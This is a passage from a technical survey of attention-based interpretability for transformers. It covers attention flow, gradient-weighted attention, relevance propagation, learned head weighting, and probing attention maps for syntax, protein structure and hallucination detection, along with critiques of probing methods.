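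Attention flows are Shapley values if the players are all positions in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through that layer. Because the algorithm computes the flow once for the whole network, blocking one position removes only that position's flow. Each position therefore adds the same amount to the payoff regardless of the order in which positions are added, and that amount is its Shapley value. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends attention flow to models that generate text, calls its own version of this correspondence trivial.

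The proof guarantees a fair division of the flow, but not of the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether the model is correct. Even the link to confidence needs evidence, because the calculation uses only attention weights.

### Weighting heads by their effect on an answer

Rollout and flow produce the same map whichever answer one asks about. If an image contains a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is also the map for "cat". Chefer and colleagues addressed this by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the output for a chosen class $c$ with respect to that weight:

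$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_h} \odot A_h \right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

Here $A_h$ is the attention map of head $h$, $H$ is the number of heads, $y_c$ is the output for class $c$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The plus sign means that negative products become 0. The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each layer updates it in turn. For models that process images and text separately, Chefer and colleagues add rules that track how much each text token uses each part of the image.

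A short calculation shows what the gradient adds. A head's output at position $i$ is the sum of $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, so

$$\alpha_{ij} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij} \, (g_i \cdot v_j)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of $y_c$ with respect to that output. The product is the attention weight multiplied by how strongly the value vector pushes towards class $c$. A sink with a short value vector therefore gets a low score. The gradient $g_i$ also passes through all the later layers, including the feed-forward ones, so heads whose output the model goes on to ignore count for little. But the update rule that links the layers still treats the feed-forward layers as if they left each position's mixture unchanged. Residual connections enter as the $R$ on the right-hand side of the update.

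Removing the negative products can give a word a positive score even when it has no net effect. Suppose that two heads each give a word a weight of 0.5, with gradients of 0.4 and −0.4. The products are 0.2 and −0.2, so the word has no net effect through these heads. The method sets the second product to 0 before averaging and gives the word a score of 0.1. The sign of the gradient affects the map, but the map cannot show that a word counts against the answer. Showing that would require a second map for a rival class.

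*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) introduced an earlier version, which multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of by the attention weight. Chefer and colleagues tested both versions on a vision transformer by removing parts of ImageNet images and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and slowly when the least relevant are removed first.

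| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Relevance times gradient (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention times gradient (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

The two gradient versions perform almost equally well, so leaving out the relevance scores, as the simpler one does, makes little difference. They beat rollout clearly in the first test and narrowly in the second. When Chefer and colleagues applied the 2020 version to the last layer alone, it scored 18.01 and 52.43. Most of its advantage therefore comes from weighting the heads by their effect on the answer rather than from combining the layers.

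The 2020 method also did better than rollout at separating objects from their background, with 79.7% of pixels correct against 73.5%. That test compares the maps with outlines drawn by people, so it is better evidence that the maps are plausible than that they are faithful, because a model may recognise a boat partly by the water around it.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers first developed for image classifiers, follows a prediction backwards through every operation in the network. It starts with the output for the chosen answer and divides that number among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed:

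$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_k x_k w_{ki}} \, R_i$$

Here $x_j w_{ji}$ is what input $j$ contributed to output $i$, and $R_i$ is the relevance of that output. If two inputs contributed 4 and −1 to an output of 3 with relevance 3, they receive relevance scores of 4 and −1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Because scores can be negative, LRP can show that a word counted against the answer.

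The rule doesn't need to assign residual connections a fixed share, because it divides relevance in proportion to the actual contributions. When contributions nearly cancel, though, the scores become very large. Contributions of 4 and −3.9 to an output with relevance 1 would receive scores of 40 and −39. Chefer and colleagues found this problem at residual connections and rescaled the scores to control it.

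Attention causes another difficulty because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, and setting either factor to zero would remove all of it. Crediting each factor with the full 2 gives a total of 4, so relevance is no longer conserved. Early work avoided parts of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank heads and stopped before reaching the input words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers also didn't pass relevance through the feed-forward layers.

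Without suitable propagation rules, LRP can do worse than the raw attention weights. In Chefer and colleagues' test on images, a standard version of LRP scored 41.94 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, compared with 23.99 for raw attention (lower is better). It also produced nearly the same map for every class, even though it starts from a particular class.

Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP (2024) for transformers. It keeps the proportional rule for linear layers and adds special rules for attention and other operations where that rule fails. In principle, it accounts for residual connections, value vectors and feed-forward layers together. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements this kind of propagation as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which takes only one backward pass.

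The special rules are design choices, and their accuracy varies with the architecture. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found LRP more faithful than the other methods it tested on three transformers for gene activity, as measured by the effect of masking highly ranked genes. But it used the same evaluation to choose the best LRP rules for each model, which gave LRP an advantage. Researchers are still revising the rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls attribution to token positions the "missing ingredient", and *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules to the individual operations that a program records, so users do not have to write new rules for each model.

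### Learning which heads to trust

One can also let data decide how much each head should count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed AT2, which gives every head a fixed coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a source, such as a sentence in a document, as follows:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of source $s$, averaged over the answer's tokens. Training starts with equal coefficients, which amounts to averaging the heads.

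To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a random set of sources from each of 2,000 examples 32 separate times, dropping each source with a probability of one half. They removed a source by blocking attention to its tokens in all layers and heads. After each removal, they recorded the probability of the original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximise the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the logit of that probability.

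Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes of the model, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights. The main alternative fits a separate linear model to each answer and needs at least 32 forward passes to reach similar accuracy. At that rate, AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers.

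Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much the answer's probability fell. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as the separate linear models fitted to a substantial number of removals. Averaged attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

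An example from Phi-3.5-mini shows why averaging fails. The model had to find the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a report on a football game. One head in layer 19 gave large weights to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Two other heads gave large weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. If one head in ten gives the right sentence a weight of 0.9 and the other nine each give 0.3 to the same irrelevant sentence, the right sentence averages 0.09 and the irrelevant one 0.27. Giving the nine heads a coefficient near 0 corrects this.

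*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against judging heads by how much they attend. Maka, Semerci and colleagues traced the effect of attention on translation across 50 linguistic phenomena and four models. They found that a head's average attention to a relation between words did not necessarily correspond to how well the model performed.

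AT2 does not explicitly model residual connections, value vectors or feed-forward layers. Each head's coefficient includes their typical effect, but it stays the same across texts, even if the head matters for only some of them. The method also counts only direct attention from the answer to a source. If the model first copies a fact from the document into the vectors of the question and then attends to those vectors when answering, the question gets the weight instead of the document. Adding up scores also does not account for two sentences that contain the same fact.

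AT2 is both trained and tested on the effects of removing sources, so the results show that attention weights can predict those effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues claim faithfulness only in this sense. The scores also helped select useful context. On HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages among many distracting ones, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the models' answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention did.

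*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. While the model is still writing, it uses attention from each of 1,152 heads to predict the effect of blocking an image region. It trains the predictor only on cases where the model's final answer was right, which may make it less dependable for wrong answers, often the ones a user wants to investigate.

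Learning has also outperformed hand-written rules in a related task. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained scores that rank a model's heads and feed-forward blocks by how much a behaviour depends on them (*Matryoshka Attribution*). On a public benchmark with four language models, the learned scores did significantly better than every other method they compared, including AttnLRP. Because these scores rank model components rather than input words, the result doesn't establish that learned scores are also better at identifying input words.

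Other methods from 2026 do not use attention weights. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to estimate how earlier tokens affect the whole distribution over possible next tokens. Two of their variants significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026) combine token-to-token influence across layers, the effect of masking each token, and second derivatives, which capture how a gradient changes. They report higher faithfulness than existing methods on several models.

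## Probing attention maps for syntax and other structure

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned one coefficient per head to predict which sources an answer depends on. Other researchers have trained similar small models, called probes, on attention weights to find out what information about a text the weights contain, such as which noun is the object of a verb or whether a summary contains an invented detail. A probe can succeed whether or not attention explains any particular prediction.

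### Building a probe

To build a probe, researchers start with texts in which people have labelled the property of interest, for example the grammatical role of each word. They run the texts through the network without changing its parameters and record some of its internal values. They train a small classifier to predict the labels from these values and test it on texts that were not used in training. High accuracy suggests that the values contain information about the property.

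*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) explains that a probe usually has few parameters so that it does not "dig" for information. A powerful classifier might learn to work out the grammar itself. Researchers also need a baseline, because one can often guess a label from the word alone or its position.

Most probes read hidden states. The best-known example comes from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, who looked for whole grammatical trees. In such a tree, a link joins each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "was" is one link from "chef" but four links from "store", although "store" comes right before it. The probe learns one matrix $B$ for all sentences, so that the squared distance between two transformed hidden states comes close to the number of links $d$ between the words:

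$$d(w_i, w_j) \approx \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, but not for their baselines. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric reason for squaring the distance. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words $m$ links apart have a squared distance of exactly $m$, by Pythagoras' theorem.

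The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* cautions that a probe shows only whether the network encodes a property in a form that the probe can extract. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), it is still unclear whether such probes detect abstract grammar or rely on heuristic and statistical cues.

Each weight in an attention map already belongs to a pair of words. Researchers can therefore compare the largest weights with grammatical links without training anything, which makes attention maps easier to probe in this respect.

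### Single heads and grammatical relations

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 attention heads in the smaller BERT as a ready-made classifier. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word with the largest weight. They compared these predictions with *Wall Street Journal* sentences labelled to show which word governs each word. Every word in a sentence except one has a governing word, which linguists call its "head" (unrelated to attention heads). They tested both directions, from the dependent word to its governing word and the reverse.

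Many relations hold between neighbouring words, so the baseline picked the word at a fixed offset, such as the next word to the right. Clark and colleagues chose the best offset for each relation.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object of a verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner of a noun ("the", "a") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Possessive | 80.5% | 47.7% |
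| Subject of a verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun that modifies a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Particle of a verb ("give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The best head for direct objects was right more than twice as often as the baseline. The best head for particles was right 99.1% of the time, but this is less impressive because always choosing the previous word gives 91.4%. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head was no better than a fixed offset. No single head did well on grammar as a whole.

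A head can also differ consistently from the labels. The head for possessives points to the "'s", while the labels mark the noun before it. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, which is reasonable but raises the head's score.

They also tested whether heads link a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one. The best head linked to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention, 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word, and 69% for a simple rule-based system.

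Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation could make chance matches look meaningful. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) provide a check in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* They applied nearly the same method, ignoring the direction of the links, to the larger BERT, to RoBERTa (a refined version trained for longer on more data), and to a BERT with random parameters. Each model has 384 heads, and the table gives the accuracy of the best one.

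| Relation | BERT | RoBERTa | Fixed offset | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.4% | 69.3% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Subject | 60.7% | 50.2% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Determiner | 96.3% | 74.4% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Adjective that modifies a noun | 84.0% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 11.1% |

The best of 384 random heads found the right word for direct objects only about one time in eight, so searching through many heads cannot explain the results. Htut and colleagues were surprised that RoBERTa scored lower, but it did better than the BERT models when they extracted the links from whole trees instead.

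Htut and colleagues looked for a single head that represents the grammar of a whole sentence. For each head, they joined all the words into the tree with the largest total attention weight. The best heads did only slightly better than a baseline that links each word to the next, even though the method took the root of each tree from the human labels and the baseline did not.

Further training had little effect on these patterns. Training BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical hardly changed its accuracies. Training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised the accuracy for adverbial clauses from 26.6% to 34.5%, but slightly lowered it for several relations between nearby words.

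### Combining all heads

If different heads specialise in different relations, a probe has to combine them to recover the whole tree. Clark and colleagues gave each head two coefficients, one for each direction of attention:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \big(w_k \, \alpha_{ij}^k + u_k \, \alpha_{ji}^k\big)\Big)$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ governs word $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}^k$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$. Training sets only the 288 coefficients $w_k$ and $u_k$. In a second version, the coefficients also depend on the two words, which the probe receives as GloVe vectors (fixed word vectors that don't come from BERT). For example, this probe can rely mostly on the determiner head for "the" and "cat".

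| Input | Words given the right governing word |
|---|---|
| None (always the next word) | 26% |
| Attention from a BERT with mostly random parameters, and GloVe | 30% |
| Distance between the words, and GloVe | 58% |
| BERT's attention | 61% |
| BERT's attention, and GloVe | 77% |

With only 288 coefficients, the simpler probe was right almost twice as often as the best single head. The best estimate of attention's contribution is the 19-point gap between 77% and 58%, because the words and their distance are informative even without attention weights. The estimate is only approximate, since the two classifiers also differ in form.

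The structural probe scored 80% on BERT's hidden states, and Clark and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain little more grammatical information than the attention maps. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough. The probe's task is easier because its score ignores the direction of the links, but the probe reads only one layer.

Coenen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether two words had a grammatical link from the 144 attention weights from one word to the other. It was correct in 85.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For linked pairs, a second classifier identified the right relation out of 30 in 71.9% of cases, compared with about 12% for always choosing the most common relation. The second classifier recognised 97% of the objects of prepositions but only 8% of auxiliary verbs.

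Coenen and colleagues give no baseline for distance, which matters most for the first result. Clark and colleagues found nine heads in BERT that put more than half of their weight on the previous or next token. A probe can use these heads to detect whether two words are neighbours, which may account for some of the 85.8%.

Clark and colleagues aim to learn what information a model has acquired, even if the model does not always use it. They state this aim in reply to Jain and Wallace's argument, and they do not offer their results as explanations of predictions.

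### Contacts and binding sites in proteins

The same comparison is possible outside language wherever experts have labelled the data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, bringing together amino acids that are far apart in the chain. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) studied five transformers trained only on amino-acid sequences, not shapes.

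For each head, they calculated what share of the attention weights above 0.3 linked amino acids in contact, meaning within 8 angstroms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. The share was 63.2% in the best head of one model and 44.5% to 58.5% in the best heads of the others, although only 1.3% of all pairs are in contact. A likely reason is that amino acids in contact constrain each other, so one helps to predict the other.

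Some heads concentrated on binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules. These sites make up 4.8% of positions but received 45.6% to 50.7% of the large weights in the best heads of the three BERT models. In the best head of the model based on XLNet, another kind of transformer, they received only 15.1%.

These percentages describe only the large weights, and the background frequency is an easy baseline to beat. Clark and colleagues' fixed offsets were a harder baseline because they accounted for typical distances. How a researcher describes a head also depends on which labels they try. One head put 49% of its large weights on binding sites and 64% on amino acids that cells modify after making the protein, which make up only 0.8% of positions, so a researcher with only one of these sets of labels would have described it differently.

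Vig and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states and attention weights. Information about contacts built up gradually over many layers in the hidden states but was mainly in the last one or two layers of the attention weights. They suggest that hidden states show what information a model encodes, but not necessarily how the model uses it. They call their analyses of attention "purely associative" and do not claim to explain predictions.

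### Detecting unsupported statements

In large language models, researchers now use probes on attention maps mostly to detect errors in what the model writes. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect statements that have no support in the text the model is summarising or answering questions about. They reasoned that a model might attend less to the source and more to its own earlier words when it invents something. For each head and each new token, they calculated a lookback ratio:

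$$r = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{context}} + \bar{a}_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{context}}$ is the average weight per input token, and $\bar{a}_{\text{new}}$ is the average weight per token the model has already generated. Because these are averages, the ratio also depends on the number of input and new tokens. If a head gives half its weight to 900 input tokens and half to 100 new ones, the ratio is 0.1. With 300 new tokens and the same split, it is 0.25.

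Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) has 1,024 heads, so each token yields 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict whether the stretch was supported. GPT-4o supplied the labels by marking unsupported passages in 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions. People agreed with 97% of its judgements in a check of 70 summaries.

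The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) in per cent, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random supported stretch above a random unsupported one, so 50 is chance. For comparison, Chuang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on hidden states, and the table includes its results for layer 28. The detector judged passages that GPT-4o had already separated in the columns for marked passages, and fixed stretches of eight tokens in the columns for windows.

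| Features and training task | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, questions | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Lookback ratios, summaries | 88.8 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states, questions | 91.4 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 57.7 |
| Hidden states, summaries | 83.3 | 84.7 | 95.2 | 58.8 |

The results for windows are closer to practical use, where nobody marks the suspicious passages in advance. On a new task, the attention detector ranked a supported window above an unsupported one only about two-thirds of the time. It still did better than the hidden-state detector, which was excellent on the familiar task but close to chance on the new one.

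The trained coefficients link more attention to the input with supported statements for some heads and with unsupported statements for others. This does not fully fit the idea that a model makes unsupported statements when it stops attending to its source. A detector using the 100 most influential heads of both kinds scored 82.8 when transferred from questions to summaries, compared with 75.4 for one using 100 heads of only the first kind. Chuang and colleagues suspect that heads of the second kind help the model stay consistent with what it has already written.

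To use the detector on the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, which has 1,600 heads, they ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear mapping from the larger model's ratios to the smaller one's. On marked passages in answers to questions, the transferred detector scored 80.6, while one trained directly on the larger model scored 93.3. The mapping needs no new labels but needs attention weights from both models.

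The detector can also guide the model's writing. Chuang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model generate eight continuations at a time and kept the one the detector rated highest. This raised the share of correct summaries on a new collection of news articles from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing with the hidden-state detectors gave no improvement on these articles, so having eight options does not alone explain the gain.

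### Spectral features and attention sinks

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, had a broader target, since they counted any wrong answer to a question as a hallucination. They treated each attention map as a network of weighted links between tokens and calculated the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that describes how such a network is connected. In these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which reduces each eigenvalue to a simple expression:

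$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{u \geq i} \alpha_{ui} - \alpha_{ii}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens from position $i$ to the end. The eigenvalue is the average weight that token $i$ receives from itself and later tokens, minus the weight it gives itself. A logistic regression then used the largest eigenvalues of every head, compressed to at most 512 numbers.

Across six collections of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.791 to 0.889 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.777 to 0.872 for Phi-3.5, and from 0.693 to 0.832 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5 both scored highest on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. Binkowski and colleagues claim the best performance only among attention-based methods.

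In their comparisons on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier using the eigenvalues of the attention map itself still reached an AUROC of 0.843. Those eigenvalues are the weights $\alpha_{ii}$ that tokens give themselves, so the classifier can detect many wrong answers without information about which other tokens the model attended to. This makes it hard to interpret such a detector as identifying cases where the model attended to the wrong tokens.

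Training also matters a lot. An earlier method computes a score from the same self-weights in each head and adds up the scores without training. It reached 0.532, while a classifier trained on the heads' separate scores reached 0.842.

When Binkowski and colleagues trained on one collection of questions and tested on another, their features lost about as much performance as the other attention features. All the methods transferred poorly to TruthfulQA, which is small and has very unequal numbers of right and wrong answers.

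Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier detectors implicitly relied on attention sinks. This is plausible for the self-weights, because the more weight a sink takes, the less tokens can give themselves. Their own detector measures how much weight collects at sinks, using only attention maps. Its classifier still relied more on sinks with long value vectors, so the useful signal seems to come from sinks that contribute to a head's output rather than from idle ones.

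Other detectors summarise the maps differently. *HalluZig* (2026) tracks how the pattern of links changes from layer to layer, and *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) uses how widely attention spreads over the text and how much this varies between layers. For models that process speech, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that attention features improved detection, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, by up to 0.23 over existing methods on familiar speech-recognition data. Using about 100 heads was enough and transferred better to unfamiliar data than using all of them, but the results varied between models and tasks.

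Moving a detector to another model is harder because the heads of two models don't naturally correspond. Chuang and colleagues had to fit a mapping even between two sizes of Llama 2. *LEMON* (October 2026) aims for zero-shot monitoring, in which a detector works on new language models without labelled examples from them.

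## What a successful probe does and does not show

A probe that detects unsupported statements can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. But a probe's success may be weak evidence about the network, for two reasons. The probe may have learned the task from its own training labels, or it may detect information that the network never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews both problems. It attributes the second to the fact that researchers train the probe after the network and on a different task, so the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on what the network goes on to do with its hidden states.

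Most research on these gaps concerns hidden states, and only some of the remedies transfer directly to attention maps.

### Random labels as a control

A probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" is a verb simply by recognising the word, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. It would then need none of the grammatical information that the network had gathered from the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabelled the whole corpus, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it occurred. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising a tag for each word. They then defined selectivity as:

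$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, with 45 possible tags. The linear probe takes weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, while the other probes first pass the entries through an extra layer of units.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
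| Extra layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Extra layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The extra 1,000 units added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so they mostly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Cutting the layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes but did not reliably improve selectivity.

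For grammatical links, the control task randomly assigned each word a rule that linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one extra layer correctly predicted 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the links set by the random rules.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe's slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may be because word identities are easier to read there.

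That explanation also reveals a weakness of the control: the random tags depend on word identity, which hidden states contain, so accuracy on them depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to design such a control for properties of whole sentences. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

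### Counting the effort as well as the errors

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a probe gives the right label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 5.49 bits if the probe gives 45 tags equal probability, and 0.15 bits if it gives the right tag a probability of 0.9. The recipient also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to send it.

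One way to include that cost is for both sides to train the same probe on growing portions of the data:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $x$ are the hidden states and $y$ the labels. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both sides then train a probe $p_{\theta_1}$ on those labels and use it to send the next portion, and so on through $S$ portions. Most labels take few bits to send if a few examples reveal the pattern, but the label of each new word takes many bits if the probe has to memorise every word.

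The other method charges for the probe directly:

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[D(\theta)\big]$$

Both sides agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's parameters, and training replaces it with $\beta$. The first term grows as training has to specify the parameters more precisely. The second term is the average of $D(\theta)$, the number of bits needed to send all the labels using a probe with parameters $\theta$. The two methods gave similar results, and the table shows results from the first.

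| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

Sending the same tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. For the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave the random tags a shorter code than the real ones.

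Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment on parts of speech, replacing the parameters above ELMo's word vectors with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the code from 192 to 294 kilobits. Code length is therefore a better measure of how regularly the hidden states relate to the labels, though the network's predictions may not depend on that relation.

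### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$. A probe $q$ provides a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

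$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The probe's average uncertainty, $H_q$, can never be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so a better probe gives a closer estimate of it. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding the information in the representation.

They also object to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so a simple lookup table gives the best possible result. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves a lot of it.

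Under their definition, however, BERT's vectors for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. This is because two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so the vectors determine the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would give insight only into the language, not into the representations.

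Their experiments instead estimate how much context adds by comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. The estimated gains in the other six were slightly negative, which is impossible in theory and reflects the difficulty of training probes on limited data. For grammatical relations in English, BERT removed 0.55 bits more uncertainty than fastText, out of a total of 4.48. This was the largest gain relative to the total in any of the languages.

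The argument is sound if the aim is to measure total information, but few researchers probe a network to learn what its input contains. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a precise definition of how easy information is to extract. Code length is one candidate. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because a probe can easily score well on either measure alone.

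### Information that a task does not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks retain information that does not help with their task. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one training set, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They compared networks trained on this set with networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

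A probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy from a BiLSTM that averages its hidden states and was trained on past-tense pairs, compared with 82.9% after the BiLSTM's ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. The probe's training and test sentences shared no words associated with tense, so memorised words cannot explain the result. The rule for selecting past-tense sentences matched existing tense labels only 89% of the time, so some tense differences probably remained in the data.

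Much of the information the probe detected came from the word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors and trained on the full data, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Probing a network that starts with pretrained word vectors therefore partly measures information from an earlier training task.

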